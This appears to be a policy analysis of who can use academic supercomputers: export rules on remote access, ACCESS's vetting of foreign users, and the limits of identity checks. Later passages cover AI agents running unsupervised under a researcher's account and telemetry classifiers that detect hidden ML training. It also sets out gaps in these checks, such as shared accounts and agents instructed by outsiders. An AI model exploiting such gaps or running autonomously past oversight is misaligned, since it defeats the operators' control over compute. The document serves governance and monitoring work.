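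Chips already abroad can need a new authorisation. If a foreign data centre starts providing computing power above the limit to restricted entities, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already providing that much before publication have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must now also warn recipients that such a change later will need authorisation.

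### Does the rule reach universities?

The rule appears not to cover machines inside the United States. The Federal Register text refers to data centres "wherever located", which could suggest otherwise, but the licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A Texas university that buys its chips from an American supplier does none of these by accepting a foreign user. BIS also says the rule aims to control computing power in foreign data centres, and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as a control on operators of chips at non-US data centres. Funders and operators therefore still control access to the machines that the House committee complained about.

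A university abroad with American chips is in a different position. WilmerHale found one notable exception to the licence requirement, for commercial recommender systems such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Academic research does not qualify. BIS calls restricted users "companies" in some places and "entities" in others. A Chinese university isn't a company in the usual sense, but it seems to be an entity, and a cautious operator would treat it as restricted.

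The limit is still high compared with most academic use. The table applies it to the public machines discussed earlier and to Shaheen III in Saudi Arabia, counting each GPU as one H100.

| Machine | GPUs | Aggregate TPP | Share of the GPUs that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus cluster outside the US | 400 | 6 million | More than the whole machine |
| Shaheen III (Saudi Arabia) | about 2,800 | 44 million | 27% |
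| Isambard-AI (UK) | about 5,400 | 86 million | 14% |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 10,752 | 170 million | 7% |
| JUPITER (Germany) | about 24,000 | 380 million | 3% |

A campus cluster with 400 H100s could give all its computing time to a university in Beijing without reaching the limit. On Alps, restricted institutions would need to use about 760 chips to reach it, enough for 190 academic users with four GPUs each. It isn't entirely clear from the lawyers' summaries whether a centre must add up the use of several unrelated Chinese institutions or can assess each one separately, which would matter to a university with ten Chinese partners.

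TPP measures speed, so the limit doesn't directly depend on how long anyone uses the chips. In principle, a Chinese university that ran one short job on 1,000 of the GPUs in Alps could exceed it, while one that kept 700 busy for a year would not. At 40% utilisation, those 700 GPUs would perform 8.8×10^24 FLOP, more than it took to train the larger Apertus model. The limit makes more sense as a way to stop companies from renting large clusters than as a cap on the size of a training run.

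Centres that work together might have to combine their totals, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Two national supercomputers with separate queues and storage probably aren't linked just because they share a login page, but a federation that automatically sends jobs to whichever site is free looks much closer to the definition.

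Open models raise a question that I don't think the rule was written to answer. If "for an entity" includes providing models to a Chinese company, a university that publishes a model's weights has made it available to every Chinese company that cares to download it. The phrase "providing SI models to a D:5 company" more naturally describes a supplier and its customer, but a European university about to train a large open-weight model would have good reason to ask BIS during the comment period. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new name for AI.)

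Most academic users abroad won't notice the control on remote use, although their universities may have more paperwork when they next buy chips. The same rule changes more for universities in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it requires a licence to send advanced chips to those countries, regardless of who will use them. Recipients headquartered in the United States are excluded from this requirement, but the National University of Singapore, for example, wouldn't qualify for that exclusion.

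The rule does little below 12 million TPP, and nothing in the United States, to keep named foreign institutions off academic machines. It does even less to prevent unsupervised training near the frontier. A Swiss or American group could train on every chip in the Alps supercomputer without coming under the remote-access control, as long as the work was not for a restricted entity.

### What Congress has and hasn't changed

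BIS may not have had the authority to do all of this. WilmerHale notes that BIS previously advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, Lawler's bill, apparently because it thought it could not control remote access without a change in the statute. BIS now calls its rule a logical extension of existing controls. If a court disagreed, the parts that regulate a foreign operator's services would seem more vulnerable than those that regulate chip sales.

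In the preamble to the rule, BIS also claims that its 2023 restriction on exporting chips "for an entity" headquartered in China always covered cases in which a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises anyone who violated that restriction to disclose the violation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and the National Law Review was openly incredulous. The test is unlikely to affect an ordinary academic centre, because one outside user would have to take up most of the machine.

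The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed it on 18 November. Unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill could matter more to American universities than the November rule does. It would amend the export-control statute so that Commerce could regulate remote access to controlled technology as well as its physical movement. Commerce could then restrict a login from Beijing to a supercomputer in Texas, even though the chips had never left the country. But passing the bill wouldn't by itself close any accounts, because Commerce would still have to decide which chips, users and purposes needed a licence, and whether to exempt academic research.

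### Rules that come with the machine

For now, a foreign researcher's access to an American machine depends largely on who owns it. The Department of Energy's laboratories have the strictest rules, set out in its *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (Order 142.3C), which the department approved on 31 March 2026. The order covers foreign nationals' access to "sites, information, or technologies", and the most natural reading is that this includes remote use of a supercomputer. The order specifically exempts some remote exchanges of information, which would be unnecessary if it applied only to people who visit in person.

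Suppose a Chinese citizen at a German university joins a project on Frontier, at Oak Ridge. China is one of the Department of Energy's "countries of risk", so he has to complete a supplementary questionnaire, and the laboratory enters his request in a central database. The Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence coordinates a records check, which must be finished before he gets access. The department recommends submitting the request at least 45 days ahead. A US citizen must approve the request, and the approval lasts at most two years. He must report a change of job within 30 days.

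A country-of-risk national normally needs enhanced vetting and approval from an under secretary or that official's designee to work in restricted areas of technology. The order exempts research under a user agreement from this requirement at several types of user facility outside the nuclear weapons laboratories, including those of the department's Office of Science, which funds the computing facility at Oak Ridge. Scientists who come to use the department's equipment therefore have a faster route, although they still need a background check.

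El Capitan is housed at Livermore, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories covered by a 2024 statute. The statute bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from entering the laboratories' facilities without a waiver, which must be certified to Congress as being in the national security interest. Because the statute refers to admittance to a facility, it is less clear whether it covers remote logins, but Livermore is unlikely to treat that ambiguity as permission to allow them.

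A laboratory's own user policy can look much more relaxed. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, generally permits foreign nationals to use its supercomputers from the United States or abroad, according to its *Appropriate Use Policy*. It refuses citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan and North Korea, people located in those countries or in Crimea, and anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list. China is not among the listed countries. Users need written approval before they store export-controlled software or data, and NLR can monitor their activity and open their files without notice. NLR last updated this policy in February 2026, before the department approved Order 142.3C. A user who satisfies the policy may still have to go through the department's vetting.

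The vetting may become stricter as the laboratories' machines become more useful for AI. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single AI platform. The order directed the Energy Department to set high standards for vetting users and collaborators, but left the details to the department. It also directed the department to make outside partners comply with export controls.

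In Europe, access to public supercomputers depends first on where the applicant's institution is. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers, reserves the EU's share of machine time mainly for users who live or work in member states or in countries associated with its research programmes. A professor at a Chinese university can't normally lead a project. The EU's share is up to half of the time on each machine, and the host country or consortium allocates the rest under its own rules. The UK's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, similarly aims its calls for applications at researchers and companies based in Britain. These conditions exist mostly because taxpayers want their own scientists to benefit, but they exclude foreign institutions more effectively than American export law does.

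The rules can treat the same person very differently depending on whether they concern citizenship or employment.

| Rule | Chinese citizen at a German university | German citizen at a university in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule, for machines outside the US | Does not count towards the limit unless the work is for a restricted entity | Counts towards the limit |
| Order 142.3C, for Energy Department laboratories | Needs a records check first; no entry to weapons laboratories without a waiver | Needs vetting, probably at the stricter level because of the Chinese affiliation |
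| NLR's own policy | Generally permitted | Generally permitted, unless sanctions apply |
| EuroHPC, for the EU's share of time | Can apply through the university | Cannot normally lead a project |

If the purpose is to deny computing power to a particular Chinese university, a rule based on employment fits better than one based on citizenship. Citizenship is easier to check because it is printed in a passport, but a citizenship rule burdens every Chinese scientist who works elsewhere and misses any American who works for the university.

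### The licence for Shaheen III

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), in Saudi Arabia, faced US controls on the hardware itself. In 2022 it chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build Shaheen III, with about 2,800 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. In 2023, before those chips were in place, the United States extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to much of the Middle East. Exporting the chips to Saudi Arabia now required a licence, regardless of who would use the machine.

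In October 2023 the Financial Times reported that people at KAUST feared its ties to Chinese researchers could endanger its access to American chips. The university had many Chinese scientists, and some of its researchers were working with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, on AceGPT, an Arabic language model.

The conditions the US government then set for this licence do not appear to be public. Export licence files are confidential by law unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Any claim that the conditions banned Chinese nationals from Shaheen III, or only people from certain Chinese universities, is therefore unconfirmed. The difference matters a lot to KAUST because a ban on Chinese nationals would affect its own professors and students, while a ban on institutions would mainly affect outside collaborators.

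The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have asked for controls on remote users, because it can attach conditions to a licence. It did something similar in its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China and Macau. The rule requires the recipient to use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. So even when BIS regarded computing time as outside its rules, it could influence who used a chip by making the buyer agree to conditions before delivery.

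The November 2026 rule now also applies to Shaheen III, but restricted institutions could together use up to about 750 of the machine's GPUs before the new licence requirement applied. A Chinese professor employed by KAUST and working on KAUST's own research wouldn't normally count towards that total. A joint project like AceGPT could count, because KAUST would be training a model with a Chinese institution, but adapting a model of that size takes far fewer than 750 GPUs. A condition in the original licence could be much stricter, and could bar a named university from using even one GPU. The United States has less of this leverage over Alps, JUPITER or Isambard-AI, because these chips don't automatically need a licence for export to Switzerland, Germany or Britain.

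## Can an operator know who is behind an account?

An operator can usually confirm that the person logging in has a working credential from a particular institution and that a named professor has vouched for them, but not who is at the keyboard, where they are or who will receive the results. This limits how well any rule barring a named institution can work, including any such condition the United States may have attached to Shaheen III. ACCESS is unusually well documented because its executive council publishes its minutes online, including those from the months when Congress was pressing the NSF to remove Chinese users.

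### How ACCESS tightened its rules

ACCESS had barred people tied to restricted entities more than three months before Moolenaar complained. On 24 September 2025 it announced that every user's email address, not only the PI's, had to match the institution they claimed, which ruled out Gmail and Yahoo. ACCESS did not change existing allocations, but it stopped processing extensions, transfers and other new requests for anyone who didn't comply. On 30 September the NSF told centres with machines it had funded to immediately bar anyone associated with the four government lists described earlier. ACCESS (2025) announced the same restriction to its users the next day.

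Staff had also reviewed the existing accounts. They removed eight users for their affiliations with institutions on the Entity List, according to ACCESS's minutes of 30 September 2025.

Moolenaar told the NSF in the House Select Committee on China's letter of 15 January 2026 that an open-source review had found numerous Chinese institutions with approved accounts and login credentials. He named the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, the University of Science and Technology of China, and all of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to China's defence industry. He asked for a record of every Chinese entity with login credentials and a list of those approved to use computing time, with their projects and machines, by 6 February. He also asked whether any had received time while Americans were waiting for it.

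The NSF raised the letter with ACCESS's coordination office on 26 January 2026. ACCESS's minutes from that day show that an NSF official also asked about people who had previously come through special approval or appeal processes involving Oak Ridge, so some past exceptions seem to have been deliberate.

On 19 February the NSF gave ACCESS two weeks to produce a plan for verifying foreign users. When applying, PIs would have to name any foreign users, give their affiliations, justify including them and attest that they were eligible. ACCESS would verify their eligibility before approving the project. PIs would recertify their foreign users every year, and ACCESS would send the NSF a list of them every six months. The NSF also wanted ACCESS's records to match the accounts that existed at the centres, and the first step was to agree on a definition of an "active" account.

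The council approved its plan on 3 March 2026. PIs would have to ask ACCESS staff to add foreign users to a project and could no longer do it themselves. According to that day's ACCESS minutes, one member observed that the restrictions had previously applied only to certain countries and now applied to all international users.

On 5 May, the House Select Committee on China announced the closure of ineligible accounts and the six-monthly reviews, and said that the NSF had implemented stricter disclosure and verification. That last claim was probably premature. Some changes may have started on 1 April, as planned, but ACCESS's minutes of 21 July 2026 show that staff were still hoping to launch the new system for international users by the end of that month. The rules were also about to change again. According to ACCESS's minutes of 14 July 2026, an NSF official had warned the council that a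 new notice on collaborating with prohibited parties would affect ACCESS from 1 October.

### What the screenshot showed

The main evidence in Moolenaar's letter was a screenshot of the ACCESS login page, showing Chinese institutions in a menu that the committee captioned as "approved" identity accounts. A Nextgov reporter who searched the same menu for "China" found dozens of academic institutions. But the web address in the letter's footnote belongs to CILogon, a login service that ACCESS shares with dozens of other research projects.

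CILogon recognises more than 5,000 identity providers, which are organisations that can confirm a user's login. Most are universities and research institutes. American ones generally register through a federation called InCommon, which is connected to federations in other countries through eduGAIN. When a user signs in through their university, the university confirms the login to CILogon and usually sends the person's name and email address. A Chinese university can therefore appear in the login menu because it joined a federation, without any decision by ACCESS.

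Several things have to happen before anyone at that university can use a supercomputer.

| Step | Who acts | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| The institution appears in the menu | The institution and its federation | The login page |
| A person gets an ACCESS ID | The person, by registering | ACCESS's user records |
| The person joins a project | A PI, and now ACCESS staff for foreign users | ACCESS's project records |
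| The person gets an account on a machine | The centre | The centre's user records |
| The person runs a job | The person | The scheduler's logs |

The screenshot is evidence only for the first row. It can't support Moolenaar's claim that these institutions had received approved accounts. The term "login credentials" is also confusing here, because the university issues the credentials itself. Moolenaar evidently knew that logging in was different from computing, because he asked the NSF for separate records of each.

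Hiding the restricted institutions from ACCESS's menu would have done little for security, though it would have avoided an embarrassing screenshot. A member of the allocations team explained in ACCESS's minutes of 24 March 2026 that people whose institution isn't on the menu get a prompt to use an ACCESS password. Keeping a restricted university on the menu may help security, because anyone who signs in through it reveals an affiliation that ACCESS can use to refuse them.

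### Who the ineligible users were

Moolenaar may still have been right about the underlying problem, even though the screenshot was weak evidence. ACCESS had already found eight users from institutions on the Entity List, so its earlier checks had let them register. The committee then reported that the NSF had found ineligible users after the committee contacted it.

Neither the NSF nor the committee appears to have published how many users were in this second group, where they worked or how much computing they used. It is also unclear whether the group includes the original eight. Moolenaar had asked for records covering most of these points, so the NSF may have given those records to the committee privately.

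The word "ineligible" makes the announcement especially hard to interpret, because under the rules of September 2025 it covered both an engineer at the National University of Defense Technology and a biologist in Ohio who had registered with a Gmail address. On 3 March the council heard that about 1,300 people with Gmail, Hotmail, AOL or Yahoo addresses had run jobs in the previous year, and that staff could immediately disable more than 700 international users. Neither figure is a count of people from restricted entities. Later that month the council was still discussing "many many users" with incomplete or ineligible records. ACCESS's minutes of 7 April 2026 list account vetting on the agenda again but give no figures.

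There is no public record of what the eight did. If each had the four GPUs that a typical academic AI researcher can use, they would have had 32 in total, or about 4% of the 760 H100s that the November 2026 export rule treats as significant. But one could have belonged to a much larger project, and some may never have run a job. Eight is probably an undercount, because an audit of user records will find only people whose records show the affiliation.

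### What a university login proves

A successful federated login proves that someone used a valid credential from an institution, but not that the institution checked the person's passport or still employs them. CILogon supports a standard that lets institutions state how carefully they verify identities, but a service that relies on such a statement still has to trust the institution. CILogon also accepts logins from Google, GitHub, Microsoft and ORCID (a registry of researchers), where anyone can open an account. When someone logs in that way, a supercomputing programme that wants an employer's assurance about them has to get it separately.

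Many genuine American users can't provide a university login. Smaller colleges often don't belong to Internet2, the membership organisation that runs InCommon, and joining costs money. The login menu therefore omitted some of the American colleges that the NSF wants to reach, although it included a Chinese military university. Council members discussed the login problem on 17 March 2026, after hearing complaints at a meeting about the National AI Research Resource. According to ACCESS's minutes, someone at that meeting had used the word "nightmare" about the registration process.

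These students can use an ACCESS password instead, but then no institution confirms who they are. A programme that required federated login would have stronger evidence about most of its users, but it would shut out people at the poorest institutions. ACCESS relies on the email rule to make up for some of the missing evidence.

### What an email address proves

If an operator sends a message to an institutional email address and requires a response, a reply proves that the person can receive mail at the institution's domain. This is useful evidence because universities don't generally give mailboxes to outsiders. By contrast, an NSF official told the council that "you can't verify anything with a gmail these days".

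However, people can keep a university email address after they leave the university. One council member said that many international people hold long-lasting University of Illinois addresses, and another said that the team had already identified this as a risk. If a researcher left Illinois for a university on the Entity List and kept the old address, it would still match the affiliation in the ACCESS database, because both would be out of date. Council members agreed that they needed to catch such moves when projects came up for renewal, but that could be months after the researcher had left.

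ACCESS also hadn't applied the email rule to existing users. In March 2026 several council members wanted to disable the remaining Gmail accounts immediately, and one worried about how the programme would defend itself if a newspaper wrote about them. Another asked whether cutting off so many people was good user support. They agreed to send a warning, allow a week to respond, send a reminder and then close the accounts. The Texas Advanced Computing Center had done something similar with two weeks of publicity, and its representative said this led to only about ten support requests with immediate problems. This suggests that most legitimate users can meet an email rule if they get some notice. It is weaker evidence about people at colleges missing from ACCESS's list of institutions.

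### What a professor's word proves

Next, the principal investigator (PI) certifies the user. This proves that an identifiable person has accepted responsibility for the user, but its value as evidence of who the user is depends on how well the PI knows the people on the project.

*It's almost like Frankenstein* (Nath, Soneji and colleagues, 2025), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, provides the best evidence on how this works in practice. The team interviewed 14 researchers and 10 system administrators at 11 universities and one national laboratory between August 2023 and June 2024. The Zoom interviews averaged 52 minutes. Two team members independently sorted statements from the transcripts into themes. When they tested the final scheme on four new interviews, their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

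The study found that access depended mainly on sponsorship. A student or outside collaborator needed a principal investigator (PI), whom administrators described as the "root of trust" for the accounts below. Seven of the ten administrators grouped users by PI. All users other than administrators had the same status on the system, whether they were visiting undergraduates or permanent staff.

The administrators delegated to PIs because PIs knew who belonged in their groups, and a central team couldn't follow every personnel change across a university. One administrator said that staff couldn't control who was doing what within a group. But administrators also said that many professors rarely used the systems, and that PIs sometimes let postdocs or graduate students make decisions about access. When ACCESS receives a PI's attestation, the person who knows the new user may therefore be someone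 else in the laboratory.

The size of the groups makes this more likely. Five of the 14 researchers had more than 20 active collaborators, and none described themselves as more than "somewhat familiar" with access control. Nath and colleagues also found that people often shared resources informally, based on trust, alongside the official procedures.

The interviews are good evidence of how delegation works, but they can't reliably show how often it fails. Participants volunteered for a $100 payment, and some of the administrators came through referrals. The researchers caution that the findings apply best to the institutions they studied. They didn't test whether PIs had vouched for anyone from a restricted entity, and the interviews ended more than a year before the NSF imposed its new rules.

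ACCESS's new process for foreign users takes some of the decision away from the PI. Staff get the user's name, email address, affiliation and ACCESS ID, along with the PI's reason for including them. They can check those details more consistently than hundreds of PIs would, but they know much less about the person than the PI does. If a PI lists a collaborator's old employer in good faith, staff may have no reason to question it.

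### What a list check proves

Screening shows whether the name an operator searched for matched a name on a list that day. In February 2026, screening at ACCESS included manual checks against the Consolidated Screening List, a searchable US government compilation. It has traditionally drawn on lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments, so staff would need to check the two Defense Department lists separately.

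A member of the allocations team doubted that institution names would match accurately across lists. Chinese universities often have several English names. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, is also called the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and a user might write "BUAA". An exact search can miss a listed university that appears under another name. A looser search finds more variants but can also flag an unrelated institute with a similar name in the same city, which somebody then has to investigate.

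The NSF approved most of ACCESS's plan in March but asked for affiliations down to the sub-unit. This makes sense because a government list can name a particular laboratory or institute instead of its parent university. An email address usually identifies only the university, so the operator has to rely on what the PI or the user wrote on the form.

Even with a perfect match, an operator would still have to interpret the NSF's instruction, which covers individuals "associated with" a listed organisation. That plainly includes an employee, but it is less clear whether it includes someone with an unpaid visiting post, or a scientist in Texas who still supervises one student at a listed university. Two centres could therefore screen the same person against the same lists and reach different decisions.

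One council member suggested that the NSF certify a list of permitted institutions so that everyone would use the same information. But the head of the allocations team replied in March that a single list wasn't feasible, because the NSF had given ACCESS and the centres slightly different instructions. ACCESS had to build a process for all international users, while the centres had to exclude people on particular lists.

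### When an account ends

All these checks describe the user at a single moment, so an operator also needs to know when to repeat them. Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)*, a standard issued in March 2026, requires administrators to end access to a research allocation after 365 days of inactivity. Teaching accounts end with the academic term.

An inactivity limit removes forgotten accounts, which an intruder might otherwise use unnoticed. It doesn't stop a former student who keeps running jobs while working for a new employer, because that account is never inactive. Purdue's rules require PIs to remove such people immediately. ACCESS's annual recertification is better suited to this problem, but someone who changes employers the day after recertification could keep access for nearly a year if the PI doesn't report it. The six-monthly list would shorten that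 period only if someone rechecked affiliations before sending it.

Closing an ACCESS account may not be enough either, because each centre runs its own user database and can give out some of its machine time without going through ACCESS. When one member asked on 3 March how ACCESS could prevent a centre from adding a user by itself, a colleague replied, "We can yell at them but we have no way to prevent them". A user added directly by a centre would go through one round of vetting instead of the two required for users who came through ACCESS. The Texas centre had begun a nightly audit to find users who appeared in its database but not in ACCESS's.

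The council disagreed about who should answer for this. The centres' representative pointed out that ACCESS doesn't own the machines and that each centre had its own obligations to the NSF. Another member thought the government would still hold ACCESS responsible and might ask why it should fund a programme that couldn't control its systems. Both were right about their part of the arrangement. Reconciling ACCESS's records with the centres' may therefore be more valuable than another declaration from the PI, because ACCESS's checks don't apply to accounts it doesn't know about.

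### Affiliation, nationality and location

An operator needs different evidence to establish a user's affiliation, nationality and location. A university login or email address is evidence of affiliation. Establishing nationality requires a passport or immigration record, which the ordinary login process doesn't supply. An operator can check location using the network address of the incoming connection, but this shows where the connection entered the internet, so a traveller who connects through a campus network can appear to be on campus.

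People in this debate often confuse the three. Moolenaar's letter mostly concerned Chinese "entities", but the notes from ACCESS's meeting with the NSF on 26 January describe it as about access by Chinese nationals. Tests of nationality and employment would exclude different people, as with the Energy Department's rules.

Purdue's standard deals with affiliation and location separately. People without a Purdue appointment must request access, and the university then screens them against lists of restricted parties. Nobody may use the machines from a "Foreign Adversary Nation" without approval from both the research security office and an intellectual property officer. Administrators must also block connections from restricted countries where this is technically feasible. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore use Purdue's machines from Indiana but needs two approvals to check on the same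 job while visiting Shanghai, even though her nationality and affiliation haven't changed.

ACCESS had more trouble deciding whom to treat as international. In January a council member said that people who were only at foreign institutions could not use ACCESS machines, even for a training course. This seems stricter than the published policy, which allowed foreign collaborators on a US-based researcher's project. Those discussing the question in March leaned towards defining an international user as someone "exclusively international". That definition would cover the chemist's German colleague but not the Chinese student in Indiana.

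That definition would create a gap for people with two employers. A professor with appointments at an American university and a listed Chinese one isn't exclusively international, so the PI might not have to declare him for the new review. He would still break the rule against association with a restricted entity, but ACCESS would have to discover the second appointment some other way, and his American email address and login, both genuine, wouldn't reveal it.

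### When someone else uses the account

Even if an operator identifies the account holder correctly, another person may be using the account. In May 2020 several European supercomputing centres took machines offline after intruders got in through the accounts of legitimate researchers. The affected systems included ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, and machines in Germany and Switzerland. Some of the intruders seem to have wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Better screening of applicants would not have helped, since the researchers were entitled to their accounts.

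Centres have since made stolen passwords less useful by requiring a second proof of identity, such as the Duo check that ACCESS uses. This is much less effective against deliberate sharing, because the account holder can approve the login. It also does not prevent a researcher from running a job for a friend abroad who has no account and emailing them the results.

Science gateways let many people share one account legally. In September 2025 NSF officials told the council that they didn't consider gateways a problem, because a gateway doesn't give its users direct access to the hardware. Council members gave a similar reason in February for leaving gateways out of the new checks. That reasoning works well if the worry is that someone will explore or damage the machine, but it is less persuasive if the aim is to deny computing time to a named university, whose staff may need only the results.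 Many gateways offer a narrow set of scientific programs, which limits what an anonymous user could gain, but the NSF's exemption didn't depend on which programs a gateway offered.

### AI agents under a researcher's account

An account's user may now also be software. An AI agent can use a properly vetted researcher's login to write a program, run it, read the output and decide what to try next.

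The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* treats anything an agent does under a researcher's account as the researcher's own action. The university also prohibits autonomous workflows, in which an agent repeatedly acts without human approval until it reaches a goal. For example, an agent may not keep changing a program and resubmitting it until the results improve. Instructing the agent to behave safely doesn't count as human oversight. Researchers can still train and run AI models on the machines, and they can use coding assistants if they control what the assistants run.

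Making the researcher responsible gives the university someone to contact and, if necessary, suspend, but it doesn't help staff tell whether a person or an agent submitted a particular job. Arizona acknowledges that agents' activity can be hard to reconstruct, and it reserves the right to stop anything that looks like an unsupervised agent, even before staff know what the user intended.

Operators seem likely to confuse scripts with AI agents, because researchers automated their work long before agents existed. A script can manage a chain of jobs like the one that produced Apertus, and those jobs might look much the same in the scheduler as jobs from an agent. Arizona's policy would allow the script but prohibit the agent. Staff could look for other signs, such as an agent program running on the login computer, but an agent on the researcher's own laptop would leave fewer traces on the cluster.

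An agent also makes it easier to use an account on someone else's behalf. A researcher in Arizona could let a colleague in Beijing send tasks to her agent, and every job would run under her name. Arizona tells users to protect their credentials and maintain meaningful oversight, but its policy has no specific rule about who may instruct an agent. A university that wants to keep a named institution off its cluster should probably add such a rule, although the rule would depend on the researcher's honesty, as the PI's certification does.

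Agents matter less for preventing unsupervised training near the frontier, because an agent can use only the computing hours allocated to the researcher, however many jobs it submits.

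## Can an operator know what a job is computing?

An operator can use a cluster's records to work out the most computing a job could have done, and can often tell whether it was training a neural network. The records don't show what the network will be able to do. Clusters already log much of this data because staff need it to bill projects and find wasted time, and operators can collect it without opening a user's files.

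### What a cluster records

The scheduler's database has an entry for every job, listing the user, the project, the number of chips reserved, and the start and end times. A job's actual use can be very different from what it reserved. Weakley, Michael and colleagues describe in *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* how Indiana University records both. When a job finishes, a script reads from its GPUs how long each process kept the chip active and how much memory it used, then adds these figures to the job's entry. Between July 2020 and March 2023, Indiana's users ran 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs. The GPUs did nothing in 53% of them, and average utilisation across all jobs was 11%.

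Indiana also uses XALT, a tool that logs which applications people run. Weakley and colleagues combined these logs with the project descriptions in allocation requests to separate deep learning from traditional simulation. An operator could compare the same two sources as a rough check on a project's purpose, since a climate project that mostly ran language-model software would look odd.

More detailed monitoring takes little processing power or storage. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, took readings every tenth of a second on a Princeton cluster with 319 GPUs. They recorded how much of each GPU was busy, how much memory it used, and how much data passed between GPUs. This took about 0.9% of one processor core on each node and produced 1.5 gigabytes of data per node per day, or about 130 gigabytes per day for the whole cluster.

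Other teams have used file-system logs, network traffic and power use. *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (Cankur, 2026) combined scheduler records with network readings to identify similar runs without any information about their code. An operator could use this method to notice when a project's jobs suddenly stop resembling its earlier ones, and ask why.

### How much training a project could have done

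The scheduler's log is enough to calculate an upper bound on a project's training compute. The operator adds up the GPU-hours from all the project's jobs and applies the earlier FLOP formula with utilisation set at 100%. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, one hour gives

9.9×10^14 × 3,600 ≈ 3.6×10^18 FLOP

The average project in the ACCESS Maximize round described earlier received about 44,000 GPU-hours. Even if every GPU was an H100 and ran at full speed the whole time, the project could have performed at most 1.6×10^23 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the 10^25 threshold. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, would double that limit, but it would still be far below the threshold.

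A whole campus cluster can also be too small. Sheinberg and colleagues monitored 319 GPUs, mostly A100s, which have a 16-bit peak of about 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, all 319 together would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The bound can be far above the real figure. For the main Apertus run, it would be about three times the team's estimate. Chip readings can tighten the bound, because a project whose GPUs were active 11% of the time can have done at most 11% of the maximum. The tighter figure is still an upper bound, because a standard Nvidia reading can show 100% for a program that uses only one of an A100's 108 processing units.

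An operator can therefore rule out near-frontier training in nearly every academic project from the accounting log alone. For the few projects above the threshold, the operator can't tell from the log whether they trained a model, because a jet engine simulation can use as many GPU-hours as a training run.

### Recognising training from the readings

Researchers have tried to tell different kinds of job apart by training classifiers on chip readings. Much of the early public data came from MIT's SuperCloud cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) describes the logs that the cluster's operators released, which cover processor use, memory, file access and physical conditions.

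*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned part of this data into a public test. It contains 3,430 labelled jobs, all neural networks, of 26 types that handle images, text or graphs. Classifiers had to identify a job's type from 60 seconds of seven GPU readings, including memory use, temperature and power. The best early result was 93% accuracy, from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Accuracy fell to about 82% when the same method used the first minute of each job, possibly because different networks load their data in similar ways.

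Naming one of 26 types from a minute of readings is impressive, but the test included no simulations and only types the classifier had already seen. It therefore couldn't show whether an operator would recognise AI training among a chemistry department's jobs.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) addressed that question more directly. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference (using a model that is already trained), and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier used nine basic readings taken once a second, and distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and a false alarm rate of 3.1%. When they withheld ordinary workloads from the classifier one at a time, its accuracy on the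 ones it hadn't seen averaged 97.6%. When they withheld a whole GPU model instead, accuracy stayed above 99%.

These results may not carry over to a university. Only 65 of the runs were scientific computing, whereas chemistry and chemical engineering accounted for 61% of the GPU time reserved on the Princeton cluster. The false-alarm rate is also per 30-second window, and an eight-hour job contains 960 windows. If staff investigated every job with a single window that looked like training, they could investigate a large share of long simulations, but they would have far fewer false alarms if they waited until most of a job's windows looked like training.

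Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on language models it hadn't seen. The most recognisable part of training was the update to the model's parameters at the end of each step, which causes a brief drop in power. The method is meant for an outside inspector who can't trust the operator's readings. A university checking its own users already controls the readings, so it has less need for a probe on every GPU.

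Power measurements can also cover many machines at once. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes identifying the programs on an entire rack with one power sensor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) modelled a meter for a whole data centre. A large training run alternates about once a second between calculation and communication between chips, which uses less power. The paper's method tracks this rhythm as its speed changes. With at least two meter readings a second, it detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

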